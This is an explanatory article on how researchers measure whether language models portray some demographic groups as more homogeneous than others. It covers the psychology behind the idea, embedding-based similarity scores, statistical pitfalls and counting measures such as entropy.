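# Measuring Demographic Homogeneity Bias in Language Model Outputs, and the Effect of Stating Identity in Prompts

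## Homogeneity bias and the psychology behind it

Homogeneity bias is a language model's tendency to portray members of some demographic groups as more alike than members of others. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The idea of homogeneity bias comes from social psychology, where, since about 1980, researchers have studied how people judge the variety within a group.

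For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT for thirty-word stories about an African American man. Two pairs of these stories show what "alike" means here. The first two both open with "In a world divided by prejudice". One hero "shattered stereotypes with his compassionate heart", the other "defied stereotypes with his intelligence and compassion", and both then inspire other people to embrace unity. The second two have far less in common. In one, a man closes his eyes, feels the weight of history and steps forward to redefine his legacy. In the other, a man wakes up in a world where color has stopped mattering.

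Homogeneity bias appears only in a comparison between groups, so the four stories cannot show it because they are all about the same group. Any large batch will contain some near-copies and some stories that differ from the rest. To test for bias, a researcher collects many texts about each of two groups using the same instructions. If the texts about one group resemble each other more than the texts about the other group do, the model has portrayed the first group as more homogeneous. The variety among texts about a single group is called within-group diversity, and Lee and colleagues found less of it for African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for White Americans.

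Such a comparison is possible because the same prompt yields different outputs. A model builds its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the next round begins. One unlikely draw near the start can send the rest of a story elsewhere. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

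*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring token has a 67% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that chance to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts the chance to 51%. Near zero, the model chooses the highest-scoring token almost every time, so stories about any group become more alike. A measure of how similar one group's stories are means little without the settings used to generate them. A fair comparison uses the same settings for every group.

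### Neighboring problems

Earlier research on bias in language models mostly looked for traits that a model attaches to a group. Lucy and Bamman found in 2021 that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about family, emotions and body parts when the character was feminine, and about politics, war, sports and crime when the character was masculine. Homogeneity bias concerns how much the stories about a group vary, rather than what the typical story contains. A model could give two groups equally flattering traits and still write a dozen different plots for one group while repeating a single plot for the other.

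Psychologists disagree about how far seeing a group as homogeneous can be separated from stereotyping it. Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011), in *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, liken a stereotype to a significant *t*-test, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by a measure of the spread within them. More spread means a smaller *t*, so on their view it is nearly circular to show that people who see more variety also stereotype less. But Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996), in *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*, describe a 1990 comparison of rating techniques by Park and Judd, in which judgments of a group's spread and judgments of how well its stereotype fits appeared to be uncorrelated. The circularity argument is strongest for a single trait. A whole person or a whole story can vary in many more ways, so it seems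 safer to measure homogeneity and stereotyping separately.

A model can also leave a group out. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for sorting research on variety in model outputs, calls this erasure. When a prompt is vague about identity, models tend to fall back on majority populations. Erasure is a shortage of across-group diversity, meaning how many different groups appear in the outputs and in what proportions. Fixing it doesn't necessarily increase within-group diversity. Suppose a user asks for a hundred short biographies of engineers and receives twenty-five each of African, Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. Across-group diversity is then as high as four groups allow. But if all the Hispanic engineers were the first in their family to attend college and return to mentor children in their old neighborhood, while the White engineers variously design bridges,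 fight with their bosses or leave to become farmers, the Hispanic biographies have little within-group diversity, and counting the members of each group would not reveal it.

In *Position*, a paper on using language models to stand in for human research subjects, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a common form of bias in such simulations, in which an underrepresented group appears more often but as a uniform stereotype.

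Machine-written text also tends to be uniform in general, which researchers often call mode collapse. Anthis and colleagues give an example from a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and earns 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people spread their choices much more widely, with a median of 17. Dhingra cites recent work showing that separately trained models also converge on similar answers to open-ended questions. This uniformity can lower diversity within every group at once, but homogeneity bias is a difference between groups, so a model that told the same story about everyone would have none. Conversely, a model whose writing is varied overall may still write less varied text about some groups.

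### Outgroups, status and power

In social psychology, an ingroup is a group that a person belongs to, and an outgroup is any other group. People tend to see members of an outgroup as more alike than members of their own group, which is called the outgroup homogeneity effect. Quattrone and Jones reported it in 1980, and Devos and colleagues cite them for the simplest measure of perceived variety, a single scale that may run from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different". Other researchers ask participants to mark the range on a trait scale that contains half the group, or to distribute a hundred imaginary members along the scale. Men and women show the effect when they judge each other, as do young and old people, and engineering and business students.

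Psychologists have most often explained homogeneity bias by familiarity, since people meet members of their own group more often and in more kinds of situation. Small samples usually look less varied than the population they come from, so even someone who reasons well from experience can underestimate the variety in a less familiar group. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the standard estimate of variance from two people falls below the true variance about 68% of the time; with twenty-one people, the figure is about 54%. A person who has met few members of a group is the nearest human parallel to a model that has seen little text about it. But familiarity cannot fully explain the bias, because in several experiments and field studies, members of minorities judged their own group, which they presumably knew best, to be more uniform than the majority.

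Such findings led to explanations based on status and power. Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that people in weak positions have to study those in power as individuals because their own prospects depend on the powerful, who can ignore differences among subordinates. Fabio Lorenzi-Cioldi proposed in 1998 that whole societies share a norm of treating high-status people as individuals, so observers of every rank see more variety among them. In *Group Status*, a 2017 review, he calls high-status groups "collections" of distinct persons and low-status groups "aggregates" whose members seem interchangeable. His account fits language models better than the outgroup effect does, because a model has no ingroup in the ordinary sense but learns from the writing of people who share a society's habits of attention. Lee and colleagues used this account to predict that the model would portray subordinate groups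 as more homogeneous, whoever is asking.

The human evidence for the status account is mixed. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) found the ordinary outgroup effect among African American students but not among White American students, the reverse of what the status account would predict. Brauer (2001), in *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, argued that most studies in the area could not settle the question because they compared only two groups. For example, if men rate their own sex as more varied while women rate the two as equally varied, the sexes may be equally varied and the men biased, or men may really be more varied and the women may have failed to notice. The same ratings also fit a third explanation, in which both sexes are biased toward their own group.

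Brauer therefore questioned members of four occupations in a German town, 24 each of doctors, lawyers, waiters and hairdressers. Participants rated where the highest and lowest members of a group fell on 16 traits, and the average distance between the two measured perceived variety on a scale from 0 to 28. On average, they gave their own occupation 16.2 and the others 15.2. The gap was somewhat wider for doctors and lawyers (1.5 points against outgroups of different status) than for waiters and hairdressers (0.6 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. The hairdressers rated doctors as more varied than themselves. Brauer concluded that the effect is symmetrical between high-status and low-status groups. Because each occupation had so few participants, the study gives better evidence that low-status groups show the effect too than that status makes no difference.

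These accounts all attribute the bias to the perceiver. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, tested another possibility, that power makes the members of a group behave more differently from one another. They ran 80 students in laboratory sessions of eight, randomly assigning four to be "judges" and four to be "workers", whose pay could rise from $6 to $10 if the judges thought their work creative. Everyone did a practice task, introduced themselves on camera, and then rated all eight people on a set of traits. The workers' ratings of the judges varied more than their ratings of one another (average standard deviations of 1.15 and 0.90), while the judges' ratings of the two groups did not differ reliably in spread.

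This difference could still be due to perception. The researchers then showed the recordings to 78 new students and told only some of them which group held the power. These observers should have seen no difference if the effect came from the perceiver's own position, and only the informed ones should have seen it if the effect came from knowing which group held power. Both the informed and the uninformed observers saw more variety among the judges. The uninformed observers' ratings ranged over 3.35 points on average for the judges and 2.83 for the workers. The judges also tended to talk longer about themselves (35 seconds, against 30 for the workers) and to mention more traits and interests, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

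The result is only suggestive. The analysis rests on ten sessions, the main effect among observers was barely significant (*p* = .048), and two other measures of perceived variety showed no reliable difference in the observer study. Guinote and colleagues also regard the three explanations as compatible, since the judges did not see what outsiders saw, which suggests some bias among the powerful. The effect of a laboratory role assigned for an hour also does not show that White Americans differ from one another more than Asian Americans do.

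If real groups can differ in how varied they are, a model that portrays one group as more varied than another has not necessarily made an error. Its texts might exaggerate, understate or accurately reflect a real difference, or show one that does not exist. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of the groups themselves, not just a comparison of the model's texts with each other. Even an accurate portrayal could do harm. Guinote and colleagues suggest that people without power vary less because their position constrains how they can act, and portraying them accurately could help keep that constraint in place.

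### Perceived variety and prejudice

Whether portrayals of this kind matter depends on how they affect readers. In each of four experiments with students in France, Brauer and Er-rafiy changed how varied an ethnic outgroup seemed, then measured prejudice (a general dislike of the group's members) or discrimination. They reasoned that it is hard to keep up a blanket dislike of people who plainly differ from one another, just as it is much harder to dislike European food than red meat.

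One experiment is especially close to the case of a language model because it used written text. Sixty-three students corrected the spelling in a travel journal about Morocco. One version referred throughout to "the Moroccans" and described them as talking loudly and drinking mint tea. The other described farmers, working women and elderly people. Pilot readers had found the two versions equally favorable. Two weeks later, students who had read about the subgroups scored 9.23 on a 28-point prejudice scale, against 12.95 for the rest. In a statistical analysis, the change in how varied Moroccans seemed to the students accounted for much of the gap.

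In another experiment, 36 groups of three women believed that they were exchanging questionnaires with three Chinese students next door. The supposed answers were either similar or varied, but had the same average in both cases. Participants who saw varied answers shared money and equipment more evenly with the Chinese group, although they were no more eager to meet its members. The researchers dropped one outlying group, and including it weakened the effects. A third experiment tested whether students would help an Arab woman who dropped her bag in a corridor. Of those who had waited in a room with a poster showing twelve very different Arab men and women, 19 out of 21 helped her, compared with 13 out of 22 who had seen a poster about fruit and vegetables.

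The last experiment, with 129 students, simulated hiring. Some participants first looked at photographs of eight Arab people and wrote about how they differed. Others wrote about what the eight people had in common, and a control group skipped the task. Everyone then read four CVs and chose two candidates to interview. The strongest CV had either an Arab or a French name.

| Task before the hiring decision | Share inviting the Arab candidate | Share inviting the French candidate |
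|---|---|---|
| Write about differences | 96% | 96% |
| Write about similarities | 64% | 96% |
| No writing task | 67% | 95% |

Attention to differences removed the gap, but attention to similarities left participants about where the control group was. Brauer and Er-rafiy suspect that participants already thought of Arabs as much alike. This limits what the work implies about language models. It gives good reason to think that varied portrayals can reduce prejudice, but much weaker reason to think that repetitive ones increase it, because the journal and questionnaire experiments had no neutral condition and the hiring experiment found no added harm. The samples were also small, and no participants read machine-written text.

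### Marked and unmarked identities

The linguistic concept of markedness bears on how researchers ask a model about a group. In many pairs of words, one is plain and general, which linguists call unmarked, and the other is more specific, or marked. "Lion" can mean the male or the whole species, while "lioness" means only the female and has an extra ending to show it. Marked words don't always have an extra ending. "How old is she?", asked about a baby, implies nothing about her age, but "How young is she?" suggests that the speaker is drawing attention to her youth.

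Identities can also be marked or unmarked. English speakers usually say "female CEO" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man, but just "CEO" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. Which identity is marked therefore depends on the setting as well as the group. Still, the higher-status group tends to be unmarked, and Lorenzi-Cioldi notes that sociologists have long described such groups as "hidden", "hazy" and "unmarked". Their members are seen as individuals because people don't mention the category.

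This complicates the seemingly even-handed experiment by Lee and colleagues, who used the same prompt for every group and changed only the label, for example from "a White American man" to "an Asian American man". Writers rarely call a man White unless race is already the subject. Much of what people write about White American men therefore says only "a man", and a prompt that states the identity may not draw on that writing in the same way. When a prompt leaves identity unstated, the model uses a default identity, and the resulting texts may differ from those it produces when the same identity is stated.

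## Measuring how similar the texts about a group are

To compare two batches of stories, researchers need a score for how similar the stories within each batch are. People could score a small batch, but 500 stories make 124,750 pairs, so most researchers use software. They write a prompt that is identical for every group except the label, and run each version many times. An encoder, a separate model from the one under study, turns each output into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A formula then scores the similarity of each pair of embeddings within a group, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores.

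### Embeddings and cosine similarity

One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training an encoder arranges this space so that passages with similar wording and meaning point in similar directions. The usual score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

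Suppose three stories about one group have two-dimensional embeddings at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Two pairs are 20 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.94, and the third pair is 40 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.77, so the average cosine is 0.88. Three stories about another group lie at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Their pairwise cosines are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.17, so the average is 0.57. By this measure, the model has portrayed the first group as more homogeneous.

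### The 2023 ChatGPT experiment

Lee and colleagues introduced this way of measuring homogeneity bias. They combined four labels (African, Asian, Hispanic and White American) with "man" and "woman" to make eight groups. For each group, they asked for thirteen kinds of text, including a biography, a social media profile, a self-introduction, and tragic, funny, romantic and horror stories. In July 2023, they ran each of the resulting 104 prompts 500 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, producing 52,000 texts. Trial runs with 10 or 100 texts per prompt had given unstable results. The prompts asked for thirty words, which kept the lengths comparable, and the texts averaged about 27 words. The model refused 50 times, mostly when asked for a horror story, and the researchers replaced the refusals with new texts.

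The researchers used BERT, a model Google released in 2018, as the encoder. BERT passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers. The researchers used the numbers from the second-to-last layer, as they had committed to do in a preregistered plan. They compared only texts from the same prompt, so they never compared a horror story with a biography. Each of the 104 prompts had 124,750 pairs of texts, which gave 12,974,000 scores in total.

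Raw cosine similarities between BERT embeddings fall close together near the top of the scale. Ten randomly drawn pairs of stories about a White American man all scored between 0.81 and 0.91, even though the stories in the lowest-scoring pair have quite different plots. In one, a man watches the sunset from his porch and vows to fight for equality, and in the other, a man breaks free of society's expectations and travels the world. To make the scores easier to read, Lee and colleagues converted them to standard deviations above or below the overall mean. Among pairs of stories about an African American man, the highest score was 1.57, for the two nearly identical stories that open "In a world divided by prejudice". The lowest was -4.98, for the story of the man who redefines his legacy and the story of the man who wakes up in a world where color no longer matters.

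The researchers then fitted a regression that gave each kind of text its own baseline, since self-introductions tend to resemble one another whoever they are about. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap with White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men.

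The differences between groups are modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans, written in the same format, about 61% of the time. For women compared with men, the figure would be 51%, where 50% would mean no difference. Format mattered more than group, with differences between the thirteen formats accounting for about a third of all the variation in the scores. A reader who saw two or three stories about each group would probably not notice a difference, but it could add up over the many texts that a popular model produces.

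### Seven encoder settings

The angles between texts depend on the encoder, so Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with another layer of BERT, two layers of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and three encoders built to compare sentences. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more alike the texts about each group were. The figures for race compare each group with White Americans.

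| Encoder | African American | Asian American | Hispanic American | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.090 |
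| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.069 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.036 |

White Americans came out as the most varied group in every row, and the sentence encoders mostly showed larger gaps than the BERT layer chosen in advance. The order of the other three groups was less stable. Hispanic Americans had by far the smallest gap under BERT but a larger gap than Asian Americans under all-mpnet-base-v2. These results are good evidence that the model's texts about White Americans differed in some way from the rest, but weak evidence about which minority it portrayed as most uniform.

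The result for gender depended much more on the group and the encoder. Texts about Hispanic women were more alike than texts about Hispanic men under all seven settings, by 0.12 to 0.28 standard deviations. Texts about African American women were also more alike than texts about African American men under all seven, but never by more than 0.08. For Asian and White Americans, the texts about men were slightly more alike under two of the sentence encoders. In the main analysis, the difference among Hispanic Americans accounted for more than four-fifths of the overall gender gap. "ChatGPT portrayed Hispanic women as more homogeneous than Hispanic men" would be a more accurate summary than a statement about women in general.

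Agreement among the seven settings is also weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be, because all of them scored the same 52,000 texts and several of the encoders are closely related. The encoders could even share a bias of their own, as *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues.

### Hardship as a shared theme

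The texts about one group might resemble each other simply because the language model keeps writing about the same subject. To test this, Lee and colleagues fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. They first removed the prompts' own words, such as "Hispanic" and "woman", from the texts. Of the fifteen topics, the two most common concerned hardship, with typical words such as "adversity" and "barrier". One of these two was the main topic in 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% about Asian Americans and 19% about Hispanic Americans, but in fewer than 4% about White Americans.

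The researchers then ran the prompts again with an added sentence that told the model not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, and collected 100 texts for each prompt. The share of minority texts containing "adversity" or "barrier" fell from 25% to 3%. The gap with White Americans fell by about half, to 0.15 standard deviations for African Americans and 0.16 for Asian Americans. For Hispanic Americans, it rose from 0.18 to 0.30. These comparisons are rough because the researchers standardized each experiment's scores separately, so a standard deviation isn't exactly the same size in both. Mentions of hardship probably explain a good part of the gap for African and Asian Americans, but they cannot explain the gap for Hispanic Americans.

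Another follow-up used stories about a chef cooking a special meal for a loved one. None of the 600 stories about minorities contained either hardship word, but they were still more alike than the stories about White chefs. The gap also appeared among the hardship texts, although only about 460 of those were about White Americans, compared with more than 5,400 about African Americans.

Each group's five most common topics accounted for 70% of the texts about White Americans, 68% of those about African Americans, 57% of those about Asian Americans and 54% of those about Hispanic Americans. The researchers had not expected this, because texts that cover more ground should be spread over more topics. The fifteen topics are broad, and two texts on the same topic can still tell very different stories. Still, the finding does not fit well with the paper's summary that the model gave minorities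 "a narrower range of human experience". Lee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings also capture finer differences in meaning and sentence structure, which topic models ignore. If so, part of the gap may lie in how the texts are written rather than in what happens in them.

### Thirteen million pairs, 104 numbers

The study's standard errors are tiny. For the African American gap of 0.33, the reported standard error is 0.00065, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the study. This gap is more than 500 times its standard error, and few results in social science are nearly that certain.

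The regression treated the 12,974,000 scores as separate observations, but they all come from 52,000 texts, and each text belongs to 499 pairs. If the model happens to write one very strange story, 499 scores fall together. A little algebra shows how little separate information the pairs hold. Scale each of the *n* embeddings for a prompt to a length of 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged, and let *m* be their mean. The sum of the embeddings is *nm*, so its squared length is *n*²|*m*|². Multiplying out the same square gives *n* terms equal to 1, where an embedding meets itself, and *n*(*n* - 1) terms that are the cosines of the pairs, each counted twice. If *c* is the average cosine, then *n*²|*m*|² = *n* + *n*(*n* - 1)*c*, and therefore

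*c* = (*n*|*m*|² - 1) / (*n* - 1).

For the arrows at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, the mean has a length of 0.96 and the formula gives 0.88, as before. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation in a slightly different form. For 500 texts, the average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of the mean embedding. The experiment produces 104 numbers, one for each prompt.

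For an average over all pairs of *n* independent texts, the true standard error is at most √(*n* - 1) times the naive one, or about 22 times for 500 texts. With this largest possible correction, the standard error for the racial gaps in the main analysis is about 0.015. The gap for African Americans is still more than twenty times its standard error, and the gap for Hispanic Americans is about twelve times. The overall gender gap is only three or four times its standard error. The gender gaps among African and Asian Americans, which the paper reports as highly significant, are smaller than their standard errors. The reversals for Asian and White Americans under two of the sentence encoders are only about two standard errors, so they might be little more than noise.

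Even this correction accounts only for random variation within these particular prompts. The regression gave each text format its own baseline but assumed that the gap between groups was the same in all thirteen. Lee and colleagues explain that they did not expect the gap to vary. If it does vary, the chance of finding it in a fourteenth format depends on how consistent it was across the thirteen, and the standard errors leave that out. A simpler analysis would compute the gap between two groups separately for each format. If all thirteen gaps were in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 4,000, which is persuasive without relying on millions of pairs.

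More texts per prompt make the average steadier without pushing it up or down. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between stories from one model was 0.123 in groups of five and 0.126 in groups of a hundred. This is an advantage over measures such as the number of different plots, which grows as stories are added. Researchers can therefore compare averages from batches of different sizes, though smaller batches give noisier averages.

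### What an average similarity leaves out

Because the average reduces a whole batch to one number, very different batches can have nearly the same score. Suppose there are a hundred stories, and any two score 1 if they have the same plot and 0 if they don't. If seventy stories share a plot and the other thirty are all different, the average is about 0.49. If half the stories follow one plot and half follow another, it is about 0.50. A group with one dominant stereotype and many exceptions would therefore score about the same as a group with only two stock characters, though readers would probably see these as different problems.

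An average cosine measures only how tightly embeddings cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how this matters using metaphors that fifteen models wrote about twelve subjects. "Time" had the highest average similarity within each model, mainly because the models so often compared it to a river. But when subjects were ranked from least to most varied by how many independent directions their embeddings spread into, "time" came eleventh or twelfth. Its embeddings formed a tight cluster, but the small differences within that cluster pointed in many directions.

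The same researchers examined what a high score means by revisiting a 2025 claim by Jiang and colleagues that language models have converged on a narrow set of answers. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Using the responses of 43 models from that work, the researchers found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of 0.11. They then had another model, Claude Fable 5, sort answers to the same prompt by their central idea. Pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70, and a fifth of them scored above 0.8. A metaphor that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief may therefore count as nearly the same text, because both are short English answers to the same question.

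This weakens a comparison between groups less than it weakens a claim about models in general. If only the group label changes, similarity that comes from answering the same prompt should be present for both groups and largely cancel out. Any remaining gap could still come from something other than ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well the cosine separates pairs that share an idea from pairs that do not. Given one of each, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the cosine tracks shared ideas only loosely, a gap of a third of a standard deviation might reflect a narrower set of stories or just more uniform phrasing. Someone has to read the texts, or at least sort them by content, to find out which.

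### Words repeated from the prompt

Some uniform phrasing comes from the experiment's own prompts. A model asked for a story about "an Asian American woman" often repeats those words in the story. If it repeats the label more often for some groups than for others, the texts about those groups will share more words for that reason alone. Suppose the label appears in 80% of the texts about one group and 40% of the texts about another. Then both texts contain the label in 64% of pairs for the first group and 16% of pairs for the second.

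*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) shows how strongly a few shared words can affect an encoder. In one two-sentence story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second version retells the story in other words and calls the man Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of fourteen encoders gave the two Alejandro stories a higher similarity score than the two stories in which the man helps the bird. For all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders in the ChatGPT experiment, the scores were 0.78 and 0.76, respectively.

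Because a single invented example could be unrepresentative, Manchanda and Shivaswamy also took short plot summaries of real films and made twenty versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. If the encoders measured only the plot, the similarity between versions would be close to 1. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder, and was 0.77 for both all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1. Results for book summaries were similar. They recommend removing names before encoding. Their experiments tested names rather than labels such as "Hispanic American", but there is little reason to expect labels to behave very differently.

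The ten random pairs of stories about a White American man hint that it doesn't. Fourteen of the twenty stories contain the phrase "White American man". The cosine averages 0.89 for the four pairs in which both stories have it, and 0.86 for the other six. Ten pairs are far too few to establish anything, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from Manchanda and Shivaswamy's findings.

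Lee and colleagues checked for this problem by deleting every word that signals race, ethnicity or gender from all 52,000 texts and encoding them again with BERT. The gaps with White Americans were then 0.34 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.28 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, almost the same as before. Repeated labels therefore do not explain the racial result, at least under BERT. The gender result, however, again changed with the method. The gap between women and men doubled to 0.073, and texts about White women, which had been no more alike than those about White men, were now more alike.

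The same check would be useful with the sentence encoders, which gave the largest racial gaps and include the two that proved sensitive to names. The check also deleted identity words but not personal names. If a model named half its Hispanic heroines Maria, the texts about them would have similar embeddings even after every "Hispanic" and "woman" was removed. It is debatable whether that similarity should count as homogeneity, since using few names is itself a way of making a group's members look interchangeable. A researcher interested in plots has a reason to remove the names, while one interested in everything a reader sees has a reason to keep them. A study could avoid the choice by reporting results both with and without names.

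Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) cleaned their texts more thoroughly in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They had five openly available models describe themselves in the role of people from fifteen groups, which combined five racial or ethnic labels with male, female and nonbinary identities. Before encoding, they replaced every identity word, name and pronoun that a model had repeated from the prompt with the same neutral placeholder. They also used one average distance for each group and prompt style, which avoided treating pairs of texts as independent. Self-descriptions written in the role of nonbinary people were still the least varied, and those written in the role of men were among the most varied. Descriptions for Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were also less varied than those for other racial or ethnic groups. Because this study used different models, a different encoder and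 a different task, it supports a racial gap better than applying another encoder to the old ChatGPT texts would.

Replacing identity terms with a placeholder hides which identity a text mentions, but not how often it mentions one. If a model mentions identity more often when it plays a nonbinary person, the cleaned texts will share more placeholders, which can raise their measured similarity. Deleting the terms avoids this problem. Running the analysis once with placeholders and once with deletions would show how much this matters.

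Similarity can also be measured without an encoder. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) represented each story by its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that story but rare in the others, and then computed cosines between the stories. For most of the models, stories written from stereotypically female traits were slightly more alike than stories written from stereotypically male ones. This measure cannot inherit associations between groups that an encoder has learned. But because it counts only shared words, it is the measure most vulnerable to words copied from the prompt, and it treats two stories as unrelated if they tell the same plot in different words.

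The language of the texts also affects how similar they appear, and this has little to do with the stories they tell. When Lutz and colleagues asked for self-descriptions of Hispanic people in English, the models sometimes answered in another language, and one model did so in 99% of its answers to one style of prompt. A batch that mixes English and Spanish will be scored as more varied than it is, especially by an encoder trained on English, while a batch entirely in Spanish will not. Mixed languages might explain why, in the ChatGPT experiment, the BERT scores for pairs of texts about Hispanic men had a standard deviation of 1.34, compared with 0.79 to 0.89 for the other groups of men. A few texts unlike the rest would produce such a spread and also lower the average, which could be why the Hispanic gap looked so small in the main analysis. Sorting the texts by language before encoding them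 would be an easy way to check.

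## Measuring variety by counting answers and words

An encoder learns from human writing, just as a language model does, and can pick up the same stereotypes. Suppose most of the passages about Hispanic women in its training text concern family. The encoder may then place any story about a Hispanic woman near that theme, so two stories score as similar even if one is about an aircraft mechanic and the other about an orchid breeder. A researcher would then mistakenly attribute the encoder's bias to the language model.

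Messi Lee and Calvin Lai raised this objection in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), although it applies to the embedding method in their own earlier work with Montgomery. They replaced embeddings with a count of short answers.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found the kind of disagreement that the objection predicts. Three models summarized interviews in which people told their life stories, and the summaries shared about as many words with the interviews for every demographic group. But with one model, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words, was higher for White men than for Black men and women. With another, it was lower for Black men than for everyone else. The paper links this to earlier evidence that language models interpret the English of White speakers better. But the encoder behind BERTScore could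 have the same weakness, and would then give an accurate summary of a Black speaker's story too low a score. The word counts can't be used to tell whether the differences come from the summarizing models or the encoder.

A more direct test would encode one batch of stories twice, changing only the group label. If the "Asian American" copies scored as more alike than the "White American" copies, the difference would come from the encoder, because the stories would otherwise be identical. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) describes a related check, which measures how similar a model's internal representation of a name stays across sentences, for both common and rare names. If rare names kept nearly the same representation everywhere, texts about groups with rarer names could look uniform for that reason alone.

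In the ChatGPT experiment, deleting every identity word left the racial gaps almost unchanged, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But an encoder could still be affected by personal names, dialect or typical subjects.

### Probability of differentiation and entropy

Counting works best when the answers are short enough to repeat. If a model completes the same sentence many times with a single word, a researcher can tally the words and calculate the probability of differentiation, which is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. If *p*ₖ is the share of answer *k*,

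PD = 1 - Σₖ *p*ₖ².

The square of a share is the chance of drawing that answer twice in a row, so the sum of the squares is the chance that two draws match. Suppose ten answers are six "park", two "café" and two "library". The chance of a match is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, so the probability of differentiation is 0.56. If the ten answers were spread evenly over five places, the probability of differentiation would be 0.80. With *k* different answers, its maximum is 1 - 1/*k*, which occurs when all are equally common.

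The formula allows an answer to be paired with itself, which lowers the result. Without these self-pairs, the first batch has 45 pairs, of which 28 differ, or 62% rather than 56%. With hundreds of answers, the two figures are almost the same.

The probability of differentiation is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of answers, if a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. The method still compares pairs, but it checks for an exact match instead of using an encoder's similarity score. Like any average, it can give very different batches the same score.

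Entropy, the other common formula, measures how unpredictable an answer is:

*H* = -Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The batch of six, two and two has an entropy of 1.37 bits, and the even split over five answers has 2.32. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an "effective number" of answers, which is 2.6 for the first batch and exactly 5 for the second. Researchers also apply the formula to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words.

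Entropy gives more weight to rare answers than the probability of differentiation does. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are "park" and the other ten are "café". The probability of differentiation is 0.18 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the ten exceptions were all different, the probability of differentiation would barely change, at 0.19, but the entropy would rise to 0.80 bits. The probability of differentiation might be better for studying the typical reader's experience, because a reader who sees two answers will usually see "park" twice in either case. Entropy might be better for testing whether a model can describe unusual members of a group, but the batches compared should be the same size, since a larger batch turns up more rare answers.

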